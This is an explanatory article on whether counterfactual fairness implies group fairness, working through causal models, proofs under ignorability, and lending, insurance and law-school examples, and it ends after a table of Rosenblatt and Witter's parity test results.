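# Does Counterfactual Fairness Imply Group Fairness? The Proof, Its Assumptions and the Known Counterexamples

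## The individual criterion and the group criteria

A prediction about a person, such as a bank's forecast of whether an applicant will repay a loan, is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another demographic group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed this individual criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) and compared it with the older group criteria. Those compare rates between groups, such as how often a lender approves women and men, or how often it refuses women and men who would have repaid. Does a predictor that meets the individual criterion also meet the group criteria?

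Not always. Suppose a lender approves every applicant over thirty and refuses everyone else. A woman of 42 would still be 42 if she were a man, so the lender would approve her either way, and the same holds for every other applicant. Now suppose the lender's advertisements happened to reach older women and younger men, so that 60 of its 100 female applicants are over thirty but only 40 of its 100 male ones. It approves 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men. (Whether a lender should go by age at all is a separate matter. Only sex counts as protected here.)

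In other settings, counterfactual fairness does imply a group criterion, so group data can reveal violations of it. How an applicant would have fared in another group cannot be observed, but approvals in each group can be counted from the records. If the counts violate the group criterion, the decisions are not counterfactually fair either. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, recommend group metrics for this purpose. They add that American courts lean towards the counterfactual question. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), for example, the Supreme Court held that a disparity between racial groups was not sufficient evidence of discrimination.

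### Causal models and counterfactuals

A claim about what would have happened needs a model of what causes what. Kusner and colleagues use Judea Pearl's structural causal models. Each model has a set V of observed variables, a set U of background variables that no observed variable causes, and a set F of functions, one for each observed variable. Each function computes its variable's value from that variable's direct causes and some of the background variables. A probability distribution over U completes the model.

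The causal graph shows the same model without the details of the functions. An arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a cycle. The descendants of the protected attribute A are the variables reachable from A by following arrows. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged, much as an experimenter assigns a treatment regardless of what the patient would have chosen.

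The smallest example in Kusner and colleagues' paper is the equation X = A + U. Let A be 0 or 1, let X be a credit score on a short scale, and let U stand for everything else that bears on the score. Membership of group 1 then adds one point. An applicant in group 0 has a score of 3. Her score had she been in group 1 comes out in three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Work out her background from what is known about her. Since 3 = 0 + U, her U is 3.
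2. **Action.** Replace the equation for A with A = 1.
3. **Prediction.** Run the equations forward with the background from the abduction step. Her score is 1 + 3 = 4.

A lender that predicts from X alone would use 3 in the actual world and 4 in the counterfactual one. A lender that predicts from X − A would use 3 in both, because X − A equals U. The second lender needs to know the applicant's group to remove the group's influence from the score, so leaving A out of the inputs does not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

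Abduction sometimes gives a probability distribution rather than a single number. If the score also depends on luck, someone who scores 3 may have a background of 3 and no luck, or a background of 2 and one point from luck. Abduction then assigns a probability to each possibility, so the counterfactual score also has a distribution.

The equation also implicitly assumes that a person has the same U in every counterfactual world, as Silva (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Silva, a co-author of the 2017 paper, compares this with a model in which each setting of A has its own error term. With two groups, each person then has one background number for life in group 0 and another for life in group 1. If both numbers have the same distribution, the two models can't be distinguished by experiment, because nobody lives in both groups.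 Yet under the second model, the applicant with a 3 might have had a 2 or a 6 in group 1.

### The definition, and the simplest way to satisfy it

Write Ŷ for the prediction, and Ŷ(a) for the prediction a person would receive if an intervention set A to a while the person's background variables stayed as they are. By Kusner and colleagues' Definition 5, Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for all features x and every group a,

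P( Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a )

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that A can take. In words: for a person with features x who belongs to group a, each possible prediction is exactly as likely as it would have been had the person's group been a′.

Both sides of the equation condition on the same evidence, X = x and A = a. The right-hand side therefore describes the same person in a counterfactual world, not actual members of group a′ who share the features x. In the credit example, someone in group 1 with a score of 3 has a background of 2. The rule X − A is counterfactually fair, but it predicts 2 for that person and 3 for the first applicant, who has the same score.

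The definition lets X change when group membership affects it, as when the applicant's score moves from 3 to 4 after her group changes. Short accounts are often unclear about this. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a fair loan process as one that gives the same decision under another race or gender "provided all other attributes remain constant", which is a different test whenever group membership affects some of those attributes.

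Definition 5 requires the prediction to have the same distribution in the actual and counterfactual worlds. A lender that decides each application by tossing a fair coin satisfies it, because the chance of approval is one half in both worlds, even though separate tosses would often come out differently. Kusner and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which the two predictions must be equal with probability one, but set it aside, partly because it is unclear whether such independent randomness is unfair. The two versions are equivalent when the predictor is a deterministic function of U and X.

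A predictor is counterfactually fair only relative to a causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same observations, and that any part of a model that survives testing is still conjecture. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, therefore separate the true model of the world from the model that an analyst fits to the data. A predictor may be fair according to the fitted model and unfair according to the true one. With race, it is hard even to say what the true model would describe. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant. They leave open whether the world where Bob is White is one where he has White parents or one where his parents themselves had White parents, and whether he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood. The mathematics cannot answer these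 questions.

Given a model, it is easy to build a counterfactually fair predictor, because Ŷ is counterfactually fair if it is a function of non-descendants of A (Lemma 1 of Kusner and colleagues). The proof follows the three steps. Let W be a non-descendant of A. Abduction uses the same evidence on both sides of the definition, so it gives the same distribution over U. The action step changes only the equation for A. The prediction step computes W from its causes, and their causes, back to the background variables, and this chain never passes through A. So W has the same distribution whether the intervention sets A to a or to a′. The same argument applies to several non-descendants jointly, and hence to any function of them.

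Background variables are never descendants of A, so any function of U qualifies. A predictor can also use an observed descendant such as X, but only if X's dependence on A cancels out of the prediction, as it does in X − A. The lemma also allows causes of A as inputs, so if race is a protected attribute and mother's race is not, a predictor may use mother's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that the problem is then the list of protected attributes, which should normally include the causes of every attribute on it.

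The lender that decides by age satisfies Lemma 1, because sex does not affect a person's date of birth. Neither the lemma nor its proof depends on how the women's ages compare with the men's.

### The group criteria

Suppose 80 percent of the lender's applicants over thirty would repay a loan and 40 percent of the younger ones would, regardless of sex. The 200 applicants then divide as follows.

| | Women | Men |
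|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 32 |
| Approved, would default | 12 | 8 |
| Refused, would repay | 16 | 24 |
| Refused, would default | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay, and let Ŷ = 1 mean that the lender approves. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar (|) after it means "among people with the same value of".

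**Demographic parity** is the condition Ŷ ⊥ A: every group has the same approval rate. The lender fails it, with 60 percent against 40.

**Equality of opportunity** applies the same comparison only to people with the good outcome, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) must be the same in each group. The lender approves 48 of the 64 women who would repay, or 75 percent, and 32 of the 56 men who would repay, or 57 percent, so it fails this criterion too.

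**Equalized odds**, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Of these, the lender approves 12 of 36 women (33 percent) and 8 of 44 men (18 percent). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced both of these error-rate criteria, in part because demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. If one group repays more often, approving exactly the people who will repay gives unequal approval rates.

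**Calibration**, Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, reverses the comparison by requiring that people with the same prediction have the same rate of good outcomes in each group. Among approved applicants, 48 of 60 women and 32 of 40 men would repay, which is 80 percent of each group. Among refused applicants, the share is 40 percent for both groups, so the lender passes. Some writers call this condition sufficiency and keep the word calibration for a stronger condition on numerical scores, under which 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 must have the good outcome, whatever their group. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) call the stronger condition calibration within groups in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*.

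The base rates in the table are 64 percent for women and 56 percent for men, and this difference alone rules out meeting all the group criteria at once. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts the theorem, due to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Chouldechova, that equalized odds and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. The theorem grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. Mitchell and colleagues report that the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that among defendants rated high risk, about the same proportion of each race was rearrested, and both sets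 of figures were correct.

So counterfactual fairness cannot imply every group criterion in every population. A lender that refuses everybody is counterfactually fair under any causal model, and it also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. But with the base rates above, it fails calibration, because 64 percent of the women it refuses would have repaid, compared with 56 percent of the men.

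### Three assumptions

*Ignorability* is the assumption that the features people would have under each setting of A are independent of the group they actually belong to, or X(a) ⊥ A for every a. A randomised trial ensures this by assigning treatment at random, so the patients in the two arms are alike on average.

*Selection* is the process by which only some members of a population enter the data. It can create an association between variables that are unrelated in the whole population, as the lender's advertisements did with age and sex.

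*Faithfulness* is the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the structure of the causal graph. It fails only when effects cancel exactly, as they do in the rule X − A if the graph has arrows into the prediction from both A and X.

Ignorability fails in the lender's data because the women and men who applied have different age distributions, even though changing an applicant's sex would not change their age.

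### How the criteria come apart

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with a counterfactual self who has the same background, while the group criteria compare different people, whose backgrounds may differ. A predictor that depends only on background variables, Ŷ = g(U), is counterfactually fair because changing A changes neither g nor the person's U. Its approval rate in a group is the average of g over the backgrounds in that group, and counterfactual fairness does not restrict how those backgrounds are distributed. If they have the same distribution in both groups, as ignorability assumes, the averages are equal and demographic parity follows; otherwise the averages may differ by any amount.

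Group fairness does not imply counterfactual fairness either. A lender could approve only women born from January to June and men born from July to December. If birthdays fall evenly over the year, it would approve half of each group and satisfy demographic parity, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision had they been the other sex. Group rates also don't show which members of a group benefit. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a university that meets equality of opportunity by admitting qualified women who faced few barriers and rejecting equally qualified women who faced many.

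The individual and group criteria also require different evidence. Hardt and colleagues call their group criterion "oblivious", meaning that it can be checked with only a table of predictions, groups and outcomes. Silva places demographic parity on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, which requires only observed frequencies, and counterfactual fairness on the third and highest, where part of the answer depends on assumptions even after a perfect experiment.

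Trained systems, like the invented lenders, can move closer to counterfactual fairness without moving closer to group fairness. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to change the visible sex characteristics of faces, such as beard and jawline, and had people discard the bad edits. They then trained classifiers to give the original and the edited face the same answer. On a task of recognising blond hair, the most effective method cut the share of answers that changed with the edit from 10.3 percent to 2.5 percent, but the largest gap between the sexes under equalized odds grew from 47 to 51 percentage points. A second method, which only added edited faces to the training data, reduced the share of changed answers to 4.7 percent and narrowed the gap slightly, to 45 points.

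None of these classifiers is exactly counterfactually fair, and the test for counterfactual fairness uses 230 edited faces, so the small changes in the gap are weak evidence, but its remaining so large is harder to dismiss. Jung and colleagues attribute the gap to features such as hair length, which are correlated with the visible signs of sex but not caused by them. A classifier can rely on hair length and still give the same answer when only the beard and the jaw change, just as the lender can rely on age. Jung and colleagues also prove that for a counterfactually fair classifier, the equalized-odds gap cannot exceed a bound set by how strongly such a feature influences the predictions, given the parts of the image that are relevant to the true label.

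## Red cars and insurance: a case where parity follows

An insurer wants to predict how many accidents each of its drivers will have. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. The insurer can see the colour of a car but not how aggressively its owner drives. Members of one race are also more likely to drive red cars, although they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. Kusner and colleagues use this example, the Red Car, to introduce counterfactual fairness. In this example, the counterfactually fair prediction also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds.

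Race (A) and aggression (U) both affect the colour of the car (X), and only aggression affects accidents (Y). With simple numbers, the equations are

X = A + U and Y = 2U.

X is a score for how red the car is, and A is 0 or 1 with equal probability. U has mean 0, variance 1 and the same distribution in both groups. Y measures accidents relative to the average driver, so it can be negative.

A driver in group 0 with U = 1 has X = 1 and Y = 2. If she had belonged to group 1, her car would have been redder (X = 2), but she would have had the same number of accidents.

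### Two regressions

Suppose the insurer fits a least-squares regression with car colour, X, as the only input. The coefficient on X is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 2, because X and Y have only U in common. The variance of X is 1.25, of which 1 comes from U and 0.25 from A. So the coefficient is 2/1.25 = 1.6, and the insurer predicts 1.6X − 0.8.

Cars in group 1 are redder by one point on average, so the average prediction for group 1 is 1.6 higher than for group 0. The two groups have the same number of accidents, so the insurer overestimates by 0.8 on average in group 1 and underestimates by 0.8 in group 0, even though it doesn't use race. A driver with U = 1 gets a prediction of 0.8 in group 0 and would have received 2.4 in group 1. The regression therefore fails both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity.

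If the insurer uses both X and A, the regression gives 2X − 2A, which equals 2U because X − A = U. The driver with U = 1 gets a prediction of 2 whichever group she belongs to, so the prediction is counterfactually fair. It also satisfies demographic parity, because U has the same distribution in both groups.

Equalized odds also holds, because the prediction equals the true outcome, so people with the same outcome get the same prediction. It would hold even if prediction were imperfect. Suppose accidents also depended on luck, and luck had nothing to do with race or aggression. The prediction and the outcome would then depend only on aggression and luck, so race would be independent of the prediction and outcome jointly, which is enough for both equalized odds and calibration. The theorem that these two criteria conflict does not apply here, because the groups have the same average number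 of accidents.

The fair regression is also the more accurate one. Its mean squared error is 0, against 0.8 for the regression on colour alone.

### Why the fair prediction has to use race

An insurer that sees only a score of X = 1 can't tell a calm driver in group 1 (U = 0) from an aggressive one in group 0 (U = 1), but it could if it also knew the driver's race. The coefficient of 1.6 is lower than the true value of 2 because some of the variation in colour comes from race and carries no information about accidents.

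Lemma 3 of Kusner and colleagues covers every linear model of this shape. Let X = αA + βU and Y = γU, with no coefficient equal to zero, and let v<sub>A</sub> and v<sub>U</sub> be the variances of A and U. Regression on X alone gives a coefficient of

λ = βγv<sub>U</sub> / (α²v<sub>A</sub> + β²v<sub>U</sub>).

Moving a person from group 0 to group 1 always shifts the prediction by λα, which is never zero. Regression on both X and A gives (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A, which simplifies to γU. The A term cancels the effect of A that reaches the prediction through X.

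Kusner and colleagues also claim that no predictor based on X alone can be counterfactually fair unless it is constant. With two groups, this claim is slightly too strong. In the numerical example, a premium that depended only on how far X lies above the nearest whole number below it would be fair, because being in group 1 adds exactly one point to X, which doesn't change that distance. No insurer would want such a premium, but the claim does hold for any prediction that always rises with X.

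Like the fair credit rule X − A, the fair insurance prediction differs between groups at the same X. For drivers with X = 2, it is 4 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. By one common measure, the average causal effect among people with the same X, race is a cause of this prediction. Kusner and colleagues see no contradiction with counterfactual fairness, because the measure compares different people who reached the same X from different backgrounds.

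Adding race to a regression does not make it fair in general. It works here because race has no effect on accidents. Kusner and colleagues give two other examples in which it fails:

- A university predicts success after graduation, and discrimination affects success directly. With Y = 2U + A, the regression on both inputs gives 2X − A, which equals 2U + A. The prediction changes by one point when A changes.
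- A city predicts arrests from neighbourhood. Race affects where people live, and living in a heavily policed neighbourhood makes arrest more likely. With Y = 2U + X, the regression gives 3X − 2A, which equals 3U + A, and again the prediction changes with A.

In both cases the regression predicts the outcome correctly, including race's influence on it. A counterfactually fair predictor would have to leave out that influence and use only the part that depends on U.

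### The general proof

Demographic parity follows from counterfactual fairness in any model that satisfies ignorability, linear or not. An appendix to the 2017 paper covers the case in which A and X determine the relevant background exactly, as in the red car example. Fawkes and colleagues later proved the general result as their Proposition 6. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) proved it independently as Theorem 5 of *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, and acknowledge that the other proof appeared some months earlier.

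Take any two groups a and a′ and any prediction y. The proof has three steps.

1. The definition of counterfactual fairness holds for every set of features x. Multiply both sides by the share of group a that has those features, and add up over all x. The result no longer mentions x:

   P( Ŷ(a) = y | A = a ) = P( Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a ).

2. Members of group a already have A = a, so Ŷ(a) is simply the prediction they receive. The equation becomes

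   P( Ŷ = y | A = a ) = P( Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a ).

   In words, group a's rate would have been the same had its members belonged to group a′.

3. The predictor computes Ŷ from a person's features and group, perhaps with some random noise unrelated to either. By ignorability, the features people would have in group a′ are independent of the group they are actually in, so Ŷ(a′) is too. The counterfactual rate for group a therefore equals the rate that the actual members of a′ receive:

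   P( Ŷ(a′) = y | A = a ) = P( Ŷ = y | A = a′ ).

Steps 2 and 3 together give P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′), which is demographic parity.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 drivers in each group are aggressive (U = 1), the rest are calm (U = 0), and the insurer adds a surcharge for everyone with X − A = 1. In group 1, 20 of 100 drivers pay it. By the first two steps, the same 20 would have paid if those 100 drivers had belonged to group 0, although their cars would have been less red. The third step compares these 100 drivers, imagined as members of group 0, with 100 actual members of group 0. Since 20 of the actual members are also aggressive, the rates match. If 40 of them were aggressive instead, 40 would pay, and parity would fail even though no driver's surcharge depends on race.

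Researchers who run randomised trials rely on the same third step when they use treated patients to learn how untreated ones would have fared with treatment. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) applies it to data on American law students. In a linear model like the one for red cars, a Black student's counterfactual entrance-exam score and college grades are the actual ones plus a constant. If the background variables are independent of race, the shifted results of the Black students should have the same distribution as the actual results of the white students. The match was imperfect with the fitted model, and some counterfactual students had grade averages above the maximum of 4.0. The paper attributes this to the linear equations. A failure of ignorability could also cause such a mismatch, and the comparison alone isn't enough to determine which is responsible.

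### How much the proof assumes

Rosenblatt and Witter infer ignorability, the independence of the background variables and the protected attribute, from the causal graph. They reason that no observed variable causes the background variables, by definition, and that nothing causes the protected attribute in any model they know of. But two variables can be correlated without either causing the other, so the inference also requires that nothing outside the graph connects them. Rosenblatt and Witter also argue on moral grounds that if the background variables represent what is within a person's control, it would be troubling for those variables to depend on race. That may be a reason to want a model in which they are independent of race, but it is not evidence that they are independent of it among actual applicants or drivers.

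Fawkes and colleagues are willing to assume something close to ignorability for sex at birth in a whole population, but not for race, because race at birth is correlated with family income, parents' education and neighbourhood. Even for sex, ignorability can fail when the data include only part of the population. The Red Car example concerns race, so assuming that U has the same distribution in both groups is a strong assumption.

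Their Proposition 6 applies to the model an analyst fits. If that model has ignorability built in, a predictor that is fair according to the model satisfies demographic parity in the data the model fits, even if the model is wrong about what would have happened to people had they belonged to another group. Equal rates therefore do not confirm the model's counterfactuals.

Rosenblatt and Witter point out that unequal rates are more informative, but they rule out counterfactual fairness only if ignorability holds. Without it, the rates might differ because the predictor is unfair to individuals, because the groups have different backgrounds, or both.

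*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions from features that depend on group membership, chance and a hidden trait, such as a student's ability. It assumes that an analyst can recover the trait from the features and the group, and it draws the chance element afresh in the counterfactual world. Under these conditions, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity among people with the same level of the trait. For the insurer, this would mean that equally aggressive drivers face the same distribution of premiums in both groups.

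In the model, aggressiveness is independent of group, so equal surcharge rates at each level of aggressiveness give equal rates overall. Parity overall is a weaker condition, because it can hold even when the groups' rates differ within a level. If an insurer surcharged the 20 aggressive drivers in group 0 and 20 calm drivers in group 1, the groups would have equal rates overall but very unequal rates among aggressive drivers.

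### Splitting the gap in two

The counterfactual rate in the middle of the proof also helps when ignorability fails. Subtract it from group a's actual rate, then add it back, and the gap between the groups splits into two parts:

P( Ŷ = 1 | A = a ) − P( Ŷ = 1 | A = a′ )

= [ P( Ŷ = 1 | A = a ) − P( Ŷ(a′) = 1 | A = a ) ]

\+ [ P( Ŷ(a′) = 1 | A = a ) − P( Ŷ = 1 | A = a′ ) ].

The first bracket, the causal part, compares the members of group a as they are with the same people as they would have been in group a′. Statisticians call it the effect of treatment on the treated. The second bracket compares two sets of people under the same setting of A, so it can be nonzero only if their backgrounds differ. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, call it the spurious effect. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives birthplace as an example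 of a variable that could produce such an effect in scores that predict reoffending.

The first two steps of the proof show that counterfactual fairness makes the causal part zero. Neither step uses ignorability, so this guarantee about groups holds in every population. The remainder is zero because of ignorability, and counterfactual fairness has no bearing on it.

| Rule | Gap | Causal part | Remainder |
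|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer, colour only (group 1 minus group 0) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Insurer, colour and race (group 1 minus group 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lender that approves by age (women minus men) | 20 points | 0 | 20 points |
| Hiring by age and sex (women minus men) | 0 | −3.6 points | 3.6 points |

The insurer's rows compare average predictions, and the gap between them can be split in the same way. The lender is the one whose advertisements reached older women and younger men. It would still have approved 60 of its 100 female applicants if they had been men, so the whole 20-point gap is remainder.

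The last row comes from Plečko and Bareinboim's example of a fictional start-up. Women are 20 percentage points less likely than men to get a job among younger applicants, and 20 points more likely among older ones. Female applicants tend to be younger than male applicants because of an unobserved factor related to both age and sex. Plečko and Bareinboim calculate that female applicants are 3.6 points less likely to get a job than they would have been as men. The company still hires the same share of each sex, because the difference in age exactly offsets the difference in treatment.

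The causal part has to be an average over the actual members of a group, as the same company shows. Averaged over all applicants, the effect of sex is zero, because the advantages to younger men and older women cancel out. Even if the causal part were zero in both groups, that would not establish counterfactual fairness, because within each group some people's gains from a change of group might cancel out others' losses.

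The causal part can itself hide effects that cancel out. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) sets out Zhang and Bareinboim's division of the causal part into a direct effect of the protected attribute and an indirect effect through other variables. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with the start-up's salaries. Women perform better by one unit, which should raise their pay, but a biased executive adds one unit to men's pay. Every woman earns what she would have earned as a man, so the salaries are counterfactually fair even though the executive discriminates against women. The fair insurance regression also relies on cancellation, because its coefficient of −2 on race offsets the effect of race through colour. That removes an influence unrelated to accidents, whereas the cancellation in the salaries removes a reward for better work.

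Plečko and Bareinboim also see counterfactual fairness as limited because it ignores the remainder. Their example is redlining, in which lenders refuse applications from certain postcodes and so turn down far more members of some minorities. They prefer to allow for a correlation between race and place without claiming that either causes the other, and in such a model the resulting gap in refusals falls entirely in the remainder. In Kusner and colleagues' example of predicting arrests, by contrast, an arrow runs from race to neighbourhood because of historically segregated housing. If the lender's model included that arrow, refusing people by postcode would contribute to the causal part of the gap, and the rule would no longer be counterfactually fair.

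## Law school grades: when the hidden cause must be estimated

The insurer in the Red Car example can calculate a driver's aggression exactly from the car's colour and the driver's race. A law school can only estimate what an applicant knows from a test score and college grades, because luck affects both. Estimates of a hidden cause can differ between groups even when the cause does not.

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on predicting students' average grade in the first year of law school, with race and sex as the protected attributes. They used a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The sample is selected, because all of the students had already been admitted. For each student, the survey gives race, sex, entrance-exam score (LSAT), college grade-point average (GPA) and first-year average.

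### Three levels of assumptions

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a counterfactually fair predictor, with assumptions that grow stronger from Level 1 to Level 3.

Level 1 uses only observed variables that are not descendants of a protected attribute. The modeller needs to know which variables race and sex affect, but not how. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect both the LSAT and GPA, so in the law school data this leaves nothing to predict from.

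Level 2 adds a hidden cause. Kusner and colleagues call it knowledge, K, and assume that it affects all three results:

- K ~ Normal(0, 1)
- GPA ~ Normal(b<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>1</sub>K + race term + sex term, σ)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b<sub>2</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>K + race term + sex term))
- First-year average ~ Normal(c<sub>3</sub>K + race term + sex term, 1)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution". In the model, knowledge has the same distribution in every group, so any difference between the groups' average results comes from the race and sex terms.

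To build the predictor, called Fair K, the modeller first fits the equations to the training data. In the abduction step, the modeller draws many values of K for each student from the posterior distribution of K given that student's GPA, LSAT score, race and sex. The modeller then trains a regression to predict the first-year average from K alone. For a new applicant, Fair K averages the regression's predictions over that applicant's posterior distribution of K.

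At Level 3, Kusner and colleagues remove the randomness by writing GPA as the sum of a constant, a race term, a sex term and an error term that is independent of race and sex. They treat the LSAT the same way. A student's error term is then the actual result minus the result that a regression on race and sex predicts. If the regression predicts a GPA of 3.1 for someone who has 3.4, the error term is 0.3. The predictor, Fair Add, uses the two error terms as its inputs, as the fair insurer used X − A.

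Kusner and colleagues compared these predictors with two unfair baselines on the 20% of students they had held out from training. They measured root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | the two error terms | 0.918 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

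Fair K's error is about 6 percent higher than the full regression's, and Fair Add's is about 5 percent higher. Some of this increase is intended. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex also bias first-year grades, so a predictor that leaves out that influence will match the actual grades less closely.

Kusner and colleagues tested only the two baselines for counterfactual fairness. They assumed that the Level 2 model was true, used it to generate students with their original race and sex and with race or sex changed, and compared the predicted grades. Both baselines gave different predictions when race changed, though the unaware one was closer to fair. Neither baseline's predictions changed much with sex, because the fitted model has only a very weak link from sex to GPA and the LSAT. They expected the objection that a method will look good on data from a model that meets its assumptions,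 and replied that researchers normally assess causal methods by simulation and that checking the causal model is a separate task. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether real students fit either model.

### Parity for knowledge and parity for estimates

Counterfactual fairness and ignorability together imply demographic parity, by the general proof. In an appendix, Kusner and colleagues nevertheless say that parity need not follow when the background variables are uncertain. Their Lemma 2 gives two conditions under which it does follow:

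- The protected attributes and the observed features determine every background variable that the predictor uses.
- Any observed variables in the predictor are independent of A, given those background variables.

The lemma also requires the background variables to be independent of A, which the surrounding text assumes. Level 3, unlike Level 2, meets the first condition, because subtraction gives the error terms exactly. Kusner and colleagues argue that if a background variable can't be recovered exactly, the distribution of the prediction depends on A, and demographic parity will not follow.

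This is too pessimistic about the posterior draws. Take one draw of K for every student in group a. The share of draws equal to some value k is the average of the students' posterior probabilities for k:

Σ<sub>x</sub> P( K = k | X = x, A = a ) · P( X = x | A = a ) = P( K = k | A = a ) = P( K = k ).

The first equality is the law of total probability, and the second holds because K is independent of A. (If K is continuous, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.) Even when the evidence about each student is vague, the draws for a whole group have the same distribution as knowledge itself. So if the model is right, a prediction based on one draw per student satisfies demographic parity.

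But Fair K outputs the average of a student's draws, and these averages are distributed differently from the draws themselves. Suppose a law school has a single test, with score T = K + noise, and knowledge K is standard normal in both groups. The noise has variance 0.25 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, perhaps because the test's designers tried it only on group 0. If the noise variance is v, the posterior for K given a score t has mean t/(1 + v) and variance v/(1 + v).

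| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 1 |
| Posterior mean for a score of t | 0.8t | 0.5t |
| Posterior variance for each student | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the posterior means across the group | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Share with knowledge above 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Share of posterior draws above 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Share with a posterior mean above 1 | 13.2% | 7.9% |

The test is noisier for group 1 and so gives weaker evidence, which keeps the estimates for those students closer to the overall average of zero. A student in group 1 needs a score above 2 to get an estimate above 1, while a student in group 0 needs a score above 1.25. A school that admits everyone with an estimate above 1 takes 13.2 percent of group 0 and 7.9 percent of group 1, although the two groups are equally knowledgeable. The gap reverses at a lenient school that admits everyone with an estimate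 above −1, which takes 86.8 percent of group 0 and 92.1 percent of group 1. The average estimate is zero in both groups.

This is not a counterexample to the general proof, because the posterior mean, as a function of score and group, is not counterfactually fair either. Suppose a student in group 0 scores 1.25, so her estimate is exactly 1. Suppose also that in group 1 she would have had the same knowledge and the same luck, but luck would have counted twice as much. Given her score, her knowledge is 1 on average and her luck contributed 0.25 points on average, so in group 1 she would have scored 1.5 on average. The school would have halved that score, so her estimate would have averaged 0.75. If her luck is instead drawn again in the counterfactual world, her estimate averages 0.5. In both cases, the distribution of her estimate changes with her group, which violates Definition 5.

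Lemma 1 guarantees counterfactual fairness for a function of knowledge. The guarantee doesn't extend to the number the applicant receives, which is a posterior mean that the school computes from her score and her group. In the counterfactual world, the school would have seen a different score and computed a different mean from it. Kusner and colleagues would say that the mean is the same in both worlds because the posterior describes the same person, which is true if the evidence stays fixed at her actual score and group.

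Using one random draw per student would restore equal admission rates, but not counterfactual fairness. If the same student had been in group 1, their draw would also have averaged 0.75 instead of 1. Two applicants with identical records could also receive different decisions.

Silva concedes that the appendix should have been clearer. It was mainly about a less standard version of demographic parity, in which the prediction must not functionally depend on A, but the wording blurred the difference between this and the usual requirement that the prediction be statistically independent of A.

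### Tests on the same students

To test whether the fair predictors satisfy demographic parity on the real data, Rosenblatt and Witter rebuilt them and divided the students into four groups by race and sex. They also built two simple benchmarks that adjust the full regression's predictions. Listing 1 measures how many standard deviations a student's prediction is from their group's average, then replaces it with the prediction that is the same number of standard deviations from the population's average. Listing 2 does the same with percentiles, so the median student in each group receives the population's median prediction.

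To compare the groups, Rosenblatt and Witter used the Kruskal-Wallis test. It ranks all the predictions together from lowest to highest and then compares the groups' average ranks. The statistic is

H = (N − 1) · Σ<sub>i</sub> n<sub>i</sub>( r̄<sub>i</sub> − r̄ )² / Σ<sub>i,j</sub>( r<sub>ij</sub> − r̄ )²,

where N is the number of students, n<sub>i</sub> the size of group i, r̄<sub>i</sub> its average rank, r̄ the average rank of everyone, and r<sub>ij</sub> the rank of student j in group i. H is zero when all the groups have the same average rank, and it grows as the averages move apart. With four groups that have identical distributions, H is about 3 on average. The p-value is the probability of an H at least as large as the observed one if the distributions are identical.

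| Predictor | H | p-value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full regression | 829 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 0.881 |
| Regression without race and sex | 221 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.933 |
| Level 2 | 0.346 | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Level 3 | 69.3 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.908 |
| Listing 1 | 0.165 | 0.983 | 0.919 |
| Listing 2 | 0.035 | 0.998 | 0.921 |

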